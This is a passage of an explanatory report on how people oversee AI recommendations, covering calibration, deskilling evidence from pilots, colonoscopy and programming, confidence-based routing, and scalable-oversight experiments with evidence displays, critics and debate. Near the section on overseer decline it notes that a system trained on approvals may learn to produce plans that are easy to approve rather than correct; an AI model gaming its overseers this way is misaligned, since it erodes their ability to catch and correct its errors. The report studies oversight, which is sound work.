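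*CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems, which also improved their calibration on science and trivia questions, but their confidence still did not match their accuracy on those questions. In *Blind Spots*, models lowered their estimates on a harder set of tasks, but not by enough, so their overconfidence grew by 2 or 3 points.

The duty engineer's firm could protect itself by keeping a separate reliability table for each kind of alert. It would quickly find a problem with backup alerts, because backups run every night. It would take much longer to find one with rare alerts, which may include the most dangerous ones.

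### Pilots who saw the aid's confidence

Even if the numbers are informative, people still have to use them well. The most encouraging evidence comes from the follow-up to the cockpit icing experiment, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006). Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect and respond to ice. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

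The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better.

Both groups had the aid and some information about its reliability, so the improvement probably came from seeing how its confidence changed. Pilots can use a drop in confidence to judge whether to follow the aid in a particular case, which they can't do from its overall reliability. The drop may also have made them pay more attention to how the aircraft was handling. The reversals matter because a pilot who has chosen the wrong response can still recover if she notices soon enough.

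### When better numbers don't improve decisions

Language models often explain an answer without stating the probability that it is correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how people judge a model's accuracy from its wording alone. Their 301 participants read answers and explanations from three models, all now old, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers.

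The models' internal confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones with AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. Participants' estimates reached only about 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing, and participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the engineer's tool added three paragraphs of reasoning to each recommendation, she might trust it more even if its recommendations were no more accurate.

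Participants did respond sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure", so Steyvers and colleagues looked at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people judged the model's accuracy better, but they did not answer more multiple-choice questions correctly themselves. Recognising a doubtful answer did not help people who had no better one. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

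Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found the same pattern when the AI's confidence was shown as a number. They paid 72 online workers to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Some workers saw how many times out of 10 the AI was correct in similar cases, and these figures were well calibrated. Those workers relied on the AI more when its confidence was high, as they should have, but their predictions were no more accurate than those of workers who didn't see the figures.

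Some of the workers also knew each person's marital status, which their version of the AI did not use. But leaving it out reduced the AI's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so knowing it gave the workers little opportunity to correct the AI's mistakes.

Suppose an AI makes 100 decisions between two options, with 90% confidence in 60 of them and 55% in the other 40, and is perfectly calibrated. An overseer who always follows it gets 76 right. If she follows it only when it is 90% confident and decides the other 40 herself, her total depends on how good she is at those 40. It falls to 74 if she gets half of them right and rises to 84 if she gets three-quarters right, even though the AI's confidence figures are equally accurate in both cases.

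Confidence figures change how people behave. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found in an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis that low AI confidence made participants agree with the AI less often and take longer to decide. The extra time is useful if the AI's errors are mostly in the low-confidence cases and people have a way to find them.

A single figure for overall accuracy is less useful. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but got only 49.8% of their answers right after seeing its predictions. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as in the past, they would have done far better by always following it. The more confident they had been in their own answer, the less likely they were to switch when the AI disagreed. In a loan-prediction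 experiment by He and colleagues, described in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), the AI's stated accuracy had no significant effect on how much people relied on it.

These experiments differ from the icing study in ways that probably explain the different results. The pilots knew how to fly the aircraft, could feel how it was responding, and could try something else if their first response failed. Most of the people answering exam questions or predicting incomes had little relevant knowledge, no new evidence after the AI's answer, and no chance to correct a bad decision. The comparison is still uncertain because the studies also used different tasks, displays, and measures of success.

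The duty engineer is more like the pilots in some respects. She knows the firm's software, can open the log and can restart an agent she has suspended. But a pilot gets a warning within seconds when the aircraft is about to stall, while the engineer may never learn that a suspension was needless and should be reversed.

She also needs to be careful about using the tool's probabilities to decide which recommendations to leave unread. Confidence-based routing does this by accepting an AI's judgement where its confidence is high and sending the other cases to people. Of the 100 recommendations marked 95% in the reliability table, she would expect about five to be wrong. In fact, 19 were wrong, and she would have approved all of them without reading them.

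## Do overseers lose the skill to judge the recommendations?

An engineer who approves the recommendations marked 95% without reading them also gets less practice at judging them, and even a modest loss of skill can make her review worthless. With the tool that was right 90% of the time, an engineer who corrected half of its errors could raise accuracy by only half a percentage point. If her skill declines and she corrects only 40% of the errors, while wrongly overriding correct advice as often as before, accuracy will be half a point lower than if the firm had followed the tool without her.

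### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge thought that automation causes this kind of loss in the people a company keeps on to deal with the automation's failures. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator the cases they could not automate. When he has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the plant, so he needs more skill than usual. But he has spent months watching instead of controlling, and a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one". He overshoots, corrects, and cannot easily tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or he misjudged his last action.

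Her paper describes three different losses:

- **Losing a skill.** Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often.
- **Never acquiring it.** Knowledge of how a plant behaves develops only through using it and seeing whether it worked. The people who supervised the automated plants of the time had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have the same skills to draw on.
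- **Losing the confidence to use it.** A skilled operator knows that he can take over if he has to. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

The duty engineer could approve a bad rollback because she has forgotten what a rollback does to the other programs, because she never knew, or because she suspects the tool is wrong but doesn't trust herself enough to refuse.

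### Experiments on people who are learning

The strongest studies assign people at random to work with or without AI, and the best-known of these trials concerns skills that people never acquire. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, a package of reusable code. Some had an AI assistant and the others wrote the code by hand. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz about the library and the other group averaged 67%. The AI group saved little or no time on average, taking about 23 minutes compared with about 25 for the other group, a difference that could easily be chance.

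The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can see that code is wrong and explain why. Reviewing an agent's work requires the same ability. According to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*, developers without AI ran into more errors specific to the library, which apparently helped them understand it. Developers who asked the assistant only conceptual questions learned more than other AI users, but they chose to use the assistant that way and may already have been keener to learn.

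The 52 developers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* did not already know the library they used, so the study did not test whether people lose existing skills. The task took less than half an hour, which is too short to show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using the library at work.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested arithmetic with fractions, a skill most adults have already learned. Some participants could ask a chatbot for the answers to the first 12 problems. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had had the chatbot solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout.

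Much of that gap may come from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass this test by copying the chatbot's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had the chatbot. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with a final sample of 585 people, and based the exclusions on an unaided test at the start. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but remained statistically significant.

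In the second experiment, 61% of the people with the chatbot said they used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who used it for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people without it. The groups had done about equally well on the opening test, so a difference in ability is a less likely explanation, but again the participants themselves chose how to use the chatbot.

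People don't forget fractions in 15 minutes. The chatbot group had missed some practice that the others got, and may also have been less willing to try once they could no longer get answers on demand. Their pay did not depend on getting the problems right, so an engineer facing a real leak would have much more reason to keep trying.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Studies of colonoscopy come closer to measuring the loss of an established skill, but their designs are weaker. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

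Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI tool. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. After the introduction, the date determined whether the tool was on, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of the 648 done without AI in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

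Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. But the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so the missed growths were probably mostly the less dangerous ones.

Something other than the AI may have caused the fall. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible causes.

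Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, more than without AI in the same months but less than before the tool arrived. A busier schedule or different patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI, and so could a general decline in the doctors' attention that the tool only partly made up for. These figures are not enough to show which explanation is right.

Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to having the tool point out polyps may look less carefully when it is off. This would be no better for patients, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

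*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) was planned in advance and followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the levels in the table cannot be compared between the two studies.

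| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the periods before and after AI in either group. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Budzyń and colleagues' adjusted estimate was 0.69. The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a lasting loss of that size, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

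The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. On average, these doctors had been in the study about 17 months longer in the last period than in the first, and would normally have improved in that time, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 examinations or fewer in the last period.

Both results could be right, because Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using the tool on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the tool is gone, which would fit Osmani's idea of a changed habit. That would not help the duty engineer's firm, which has no plan to take her tool away.

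A longer study is consistent with the Norwegian one. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed a Japanese centre for three years with the tool installed in half of its examination rooms. Detection did not decline in the rooms without it, where doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved and weaker ones showed no significant change. Doctors may improve over three years for many reasons besides the tool.

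A letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), questions whether the detection rate, the standard measure, shows how well doctors find dangerous growths. Doctors found larger adenomas more often in the examinations without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter proposes that the tool distracts doctors with trivial growths. Differences between the patients could also have contributed, although the researchers had matched the two groups. If the letter is right, a doctor's detection rate could stay the same while she gets worse at finding dangerous growths.

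### What airline pilots kept

Pilots have supervised automation for much longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, with and without the systems that normally fly and navigate the aircraft. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which shows pilots what control inputs to make) switched off, yet most could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well.

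The pilots had more trouble with the mental work. None had kept practicing navigation by radio beacons without the flight computer. When they had to do it, they could still operate the equipment but often lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, three descended below the permitted minimum height, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error.

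Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not identify the problem or act on it in time. When the altimeter was faulty, 11 of the 16 pilots compared it with the working ones in the cockpit, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 flew until the stall warning went off, and half of those tested set it off at least four times. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling readings in their airline's refresher training did no better, perhaps because such training covers only a few familiar failures.

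The duty engineer could have the same difficulty with a bad recommendation. She may sense that a message is odd but not know what to check or what to do instead.

Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once and had no earlier results for comparison, so they could not separate skills the pilots had lost from skills they never had, although all 16 said they had trained thoroughly in radio navigation. Better evidence of loss comes from an experiment they describe, published in 1971 by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' control skills survived well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated significantly. However, stopping flying altogether is a more drastic break than supervising an autopilot.

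During the 2014 test, a researcher asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. But the study measured mind wandering and errors on the same day in the simulator, so the pilots who made errors may have been less attentive only that day.

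### Losing the confidence to disagree

None of these studies measured whether people lost confidence in a skill they still had. Liu and colleagues came closest by counting how often people skipped a problem when there was no penalty for skipping. In their first experiment, people who had used the chatbot skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others. In the second, the figures were 10% and 7%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Skipping is an imperfect sign of lost confidence because people can also skip a problem out of boredom.

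The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues offers more direct evidence, because participants lost confidence in their unaided judgements even though these were as accurate as before. The experiment shows how quickly confidence can fall, but not whether the fall lasts.

An overseer may also defer to the tool even when she is confident in her own judgment. Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that an expert who wrongly overrules an AI has to defend the decision, so agreeing may seem less risky. If the engineer refuses a suspension and the leak is real, her manager will ask why, but if she approves a needless suspension, she can say she followed the tool's recommendation.

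### Learning what each remedy does

The duty engineer has to judge both whether the leak is real and whether "suspend the agent" is the right response, and these studies barely examine the second skill. When a leak is fairly unlikely, for instance, cutting the agent's network access can be better than suspending it. An engineer can make that comparison, even roughly, because she has cut the network access of some agents, suspended others, and seen what broke.

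A recommender takes away much of that practice even if she reads every log. She still practises judging leaks, but the tool has already chosen the remedy, so she no longer has to list the options, predict what each would do and find out whether she was right. Bainbridge wrote that an operator who follows advice gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". After two years at forty recommendations a week, the engineer may have approved 4,000 suspensions and never cut an agent's network access. She would then have little basis for noticing when a suspension was a mistake because a milder remedy would have worked.

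The studies of programmers, doctors and pilots did not test whether overseers lose the skill to judge recommendations, so that claim is an inference. The colonoscopy tools only mark a spot on the screen, much like a status display, and the doctor still decides what to remove. Liu and colleagues came closer to testing it when they compared people who asked for answers with people who asked for hints, but the participants were working on fractions and were not assigned to either group.

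The loss may be smaller than the argument implies. The engineer still sees the results of the remedies she approves, and other teams will complain if a suspension stops their programs. She might learn more from watching a good tool than from her own early mistakes. But she would learn least about the remedies the tool seldom recommends, which she would need to know to notice when it has left out a better option.

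### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues take the strongest position, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseeing an agent requires vigilance, critical judgement and knowledge of the work. People keep these abilities by looking for evidence, comparing explanations and solving problems, and they have fewer chances to do this when they use an agent. People come to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. Newcomers who use agents from the start may never learn the work well enough to take over when an agent fails. *The oversight paradox*, an article published by the World Economic Forum, goes further, concluding that better AI can weaken oversight because people hand over more of the work.

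Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' responses. A tired overseer approves a plan quickly if it reads well, so a system that learns from approvals may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve. Similarly, a recommender scored by its agreement with analysts, as Microsoft's security tool was, could appear to improve only because analysts had started to follow it without checking.

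Much of the evidence in Mitchell and colleagues' position paper comes from people who used AI to do a task or who reported trouble staying attentive. This evidence makes a decline in skill plausible, but it does not come from tracking the same overseers over months to see whether they catch fewer errors. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts, and the person has to keep track of a plan as it unfolds.

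Others reply that an aid can also teach. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese colonoscopy study, argues that a detection tool can help already proficient doctors improve, with benefits that last when the tool is off. It compares the tool to satellite navigation, which helps only someone who can drive. In a study by Jain and colleagues, raters checking AI output also improved with practice.

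The two positions are compatible, because the doctors using the colonoscopy tools kept most of their practice. They still examined patients themselves, and when the tool marked a polyp they had missed, they could look at it immediately and learn from it. The developers who handed their coding to an assistant had fewer chances to make mistakes and understand them. An engineer would keep more of her practice, as the doctors did, if she decided on a remedy before reading the tool's or regularly handled some alerts without it.

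Bainbridge accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in their ordinary work. Reviewing forty recommendations a week could maintain the engineer's judgement in the same way, provided she thinks them through and finds out which were wrong. But the better the tool is, the fewer errors she has to learn from. It makes about 200 errors a year if it is right 90% of the time, but only about 20 if it is right 99% of the time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

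## What have tests of AI-assisted checking of AI output found?

In most of the experiments described so far, a machine advised people about an aircraft, a patient or an exam question. AI developers have a problem closer to the duty engineer's. They need people to judge an AI's output, often with help from another AI, and they use those judgements to train and test their models. Judging gets harder as models answer questions that few people could answer themselves. Researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*, or *amplified oversight* at Google DeepMind.

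### Sending people the uncertain cases

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI rater judge whether 1,918 sentences were accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

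The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. They used the share of attempts that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence. This figure was fairly well calibrated, unlike many of the probabilities that language models give when asked.

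The AI rater was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individually, the 475 online crowd workers were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among the five or so workers who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, though an appendix gives 84.7%.

Jain and colleagues then tried confidence-based routing. They accepted the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used the workers' majority verdict for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers 71.3%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, a small but statistically significant improvement on the AI alone. The size of the gain follows from a simple formula:

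gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

Here the gain is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. People can therefore improve accuracy even if the AI is better overall, as long as they are better on the cases they receive. For this to happen, the AI must be less confident where it makes mistakes, and people must not find the same cases equally hard. The AI's accuracy was 27 points lower on the 280 sentences than on the full set, while the workers' accuracy was only about 9 points lower.

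Routing doesn't correct mistakes the AI makes confidently. The published figures imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it kept, about 60% of all the mistakes left after routing. Even if the workers had judged their 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be a little smaller on new material. However, a range of other thresholds worked too.

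People must also be able to fix the problems that reach them. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, where an algorithm passed some customer-service chats from an AI agent to staff. The staff maintained service quality when the agent had met a technical problem it could not solve, but were less effective when the customer was already upset.

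### What to show beside the sentence

The 280 uncertain sentences gave Jain and colleagues a good place to test AI assistance, because the assistant was worse at them than the people it was assisting. They divided a pool of crowd workers into ten groups of about 72:

- One group had no assistance.
- One saw the AI's web searches and their results.
- One saw the search results and the quotations that the AI had selected as evidence.
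- Six saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning (always together with the evidence), its verdict and its confidence.
- One saw two full analyses, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

Only the group with search results and evidence did significantly better than the group without assistance. The table gives individual workers' accuracy on the 280 sentences. The 45% is an estimate based on the other two figures in its row.

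| What workers saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Showing workers evidence helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when it was right, but also led workers to accept many of its mistakes, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. A verdict shown with a confidence figure but no reasoning also caused significant over-reliance. The verdict alone did not cause significant over-reliance, although workers were slightly less accurate than without assistance when it was wrong.

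The workers had instructions to be critical because the assistant made mistakes, and the display carried a notice that it could be misleading. In a follow-up, the researchers offered to double the pay of workers who got at least 80% right, but this did not reduce over-reliance on the display with reasoning and a verdict.

A quotation can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it, because a worker can read it and reach a different conclusion. That may be why evidence did no harm. The pattern also resembles the result of the icing experiment, in which wrong commands did more damage than wrong status reports.

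Whether to add the verdict depends on how often it is right. With the fuller display in the table, people scored about 7 points higher than with evidence alone when the AI was right, and about 19 points lower when it was wrong. If people always reacted this way, the fuller display would be better wherever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Routing sends people the cases where the AI is least reliable, which makes a verdict less useful to them. Some of the fuller displays helped workers more than evidence alone on sentences where the AI was confident, but on those sentences the AI by itself was more accurate than people with any of the displays.

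The display with two opposing analyses neither helped workers when the AI's own verdict was right nor hurt them when it was wrong. Workers may have ignored it, since it contained twice as much text as any other display. Every display slowed workers down, and those that showed only searches or evidence were among the slowest to use.

### When the raters improved

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with 264 workers to get enough ratings for a majority vote. Routing the 280 sentences to these workers raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, two points higher than routing them to unaided workers. But workers from the earlier experiments could take part again, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

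A later wave of experiments supports that suspicion. By then the pool of workers had more fact-checking experience, and their individual accuracy without assistance had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The table shows the overall accuracy of routing when different groups judged the 280 sentences by majority vote.

| Who judged the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
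| The AI (no routing) | 87.7% |
| Unaided workers, first wave | 89.3% |
| Workers with evidence, some of them practised | 91.3% |
| Unaided workers, later wave | 90.3% |
| Workers with evidence, later wave | 90.5% |
| Workers with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, later wave | 88.9% |

The number of votes per sentence differed between waves, so small differences between waves mean little. Within the later wave, evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, a statistically significant drop. Workers who have become good at a task make fewer mistakes for the AI's verdict to correct, and more of their judgements are correct ones that it could lead them to change.

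This suggests that one test is not enough for a firm to settle the design of its tool. A display that helps the duty engineer in her first month could make her decisions worse a year later. The reverse could happen if the AI improves faster than she does. The AI rater in these experiments is old, and there might be few cases where people do better than a more capable one.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

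The crowd workers usually spent only a few minutes on a sentence, so more time might have helped them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people much longer, paying 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two possible answers.

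Participants first stated how likely each answer was. They then read an answer and supporting argument from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and stated their probabilities again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools and gave a last estimate. Half of them also had a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could use to check its answer.

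Participants with the list were right on 73% of the questions and those without it on 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so someone who accepted all its answers would have matched that score and saved about 16 hours of research.

The list may have failed because its suggestions were not very good. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In the first wave of the experiment, participants with the list did slightly but significantly worse than those without it. This difference disappeared in the second wave, when participants could take longer and earn $15 for each correct answer.

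After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their notes suggest this was because many had found nothing that contradicted the answer and counted this in its favour. One participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues attribute the pattern to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes.

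Some increase in confidence would have been reasonable, however. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose 30% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If the research turns up no problem, the chance that the answer is right rises to 81%:

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 0.81

A careful person who looks for an error and finds none should become more confident in the answer, even though it will sometimes be wrong. But if their research could not have exposed the error, their confidence should stay at 75%. Participants in this experiment were no more accurate than if they had simply deferred to GPT-4, so they must have either seldom found its errors or rejected about as many of its right answers as they corrected wrong ones.

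The duty engineer could make the same mistake with a log. If she searches it for signs that the agent was only copying a backup and finds none, she will feel more certain that there was a leak, but this is justified only if the log would have recorded the instruction to make the backup.

Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who answered the questions without AI help. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people in the main experiment. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, and another two scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the researchers did not assign them at random. But reading GPT-4's answer first may have moved the scores of both the strongest and the weakest participants closer to GPT-4's own accuracy.

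In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people discussed similar questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and participants were right 71% of the time after the conversation. Half of the participants had first read arguments for both answers. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the other half, but they did better on questions that the model got wrong, though this comparison was exploratory. The final probabilities they gave were less accurate overall than the other half's.

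These results are less encouraging than those of an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the conference version of the paper by Recchia's team, includes a new analysis of those conversations. On factual questions, people who answered correctly exchanged fewer messages with the model (an average of 4.5, versus 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly). They may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

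This is a sensible strategy, and it can outperform the person or the model alone even if nobody detects a mistake in the model's reasoning. It stops working once the model knows everything the person knows. The length of the conversations is weak evidence that people used this strategy, because harder questions would also have led to longer conversations and more wrong answers.

### Evidence one click away

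The freelancers had to find their own evidence, but *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) put it on the same screen as the AI's verdict. The study's 208 participants each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. A language model labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage, and participants could click to open the two documents it had used. Some participants also read an explanation of the verdict, others read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the rest read no explanation.

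Participants chose either to use the AI's verdict on the claim or to do more research, much as the duty engineer can approve a recommendation or investigate it. They did not have to say whether the claim was true. The researchers had picked the claims so that half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants used the verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. Neither kind of explanation detectably changed how often they used the verdict.

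About 64% of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that offered links to outside websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the explanation in 52%. But explanations seem to have replaced some of the checking, since 83% of people without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one.

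Every group had access to the evidence, so the results can't show whether that access prevented over-reliance. Choosing "more research" also took participants no extra effort, because they did not have to carry it out. If the duty engineer had a tool that was right 90% of the time, and accepted right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as these participants, only about 5% of the recommendations she accepted would be wrong. She would also have to investigate about 30% of all recommendations, and nearly four-fifths of those would be right.

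A difference in comparison groups may explain why the finding about explanations seems to conflict with that of Jain and colleagues, who found the worst over-reliance when workers saw reasoning and a verdict together. Their comparison group saw nothing from the AI, while everyone in the experiment by Warren and colleagues saw a verdict and a certainty figure. If the verdict and figure cause much of the over-reliance, adding an explanation might not change it much.

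Evidence can mislead people too. Warren and colleagues did not name the sources of the documents, and some participants tried to guess how reliable the documents were, for example by treating statistics as a sign of credibility. The researchers warn that a system could quote selectively to support a false conclusion. Participants often noticed when the AI had misread a document, but this would be harder with longer or more complicated documents.

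### Critics and debates

Researchers have also tried giving people an AI critic or a debate between two AIs. In 2024, OpenAI published CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code written by AI. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts that the original experiments used image classification, and that the debaters helped a judge who had limited information by revealing more. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text, but later debates did help when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see.

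The most favourable recent result with human judges is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked people about little-known developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but did not improve among those who instead questioned a single AI adviser (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

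The single adviser resembles a recommender, but the researchers told it to argue for the wrong answer half of the time, so following it blindly would have produced a score of 50%. A real recommender proposes the option it rates best, and following a good one blindly would often do much better than 57.6%. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten simply consulting a strong model that chose its own answer. The experiment by Carro and colleagues did not make that comparison.

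Some of their other results are relevant to how a firm might use several reviewers. When people voted independently after a debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, and letting people discuss the question first brought no further benefit. Confident judgements were also more accurate. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 75% of those made with at least 85% confidence.

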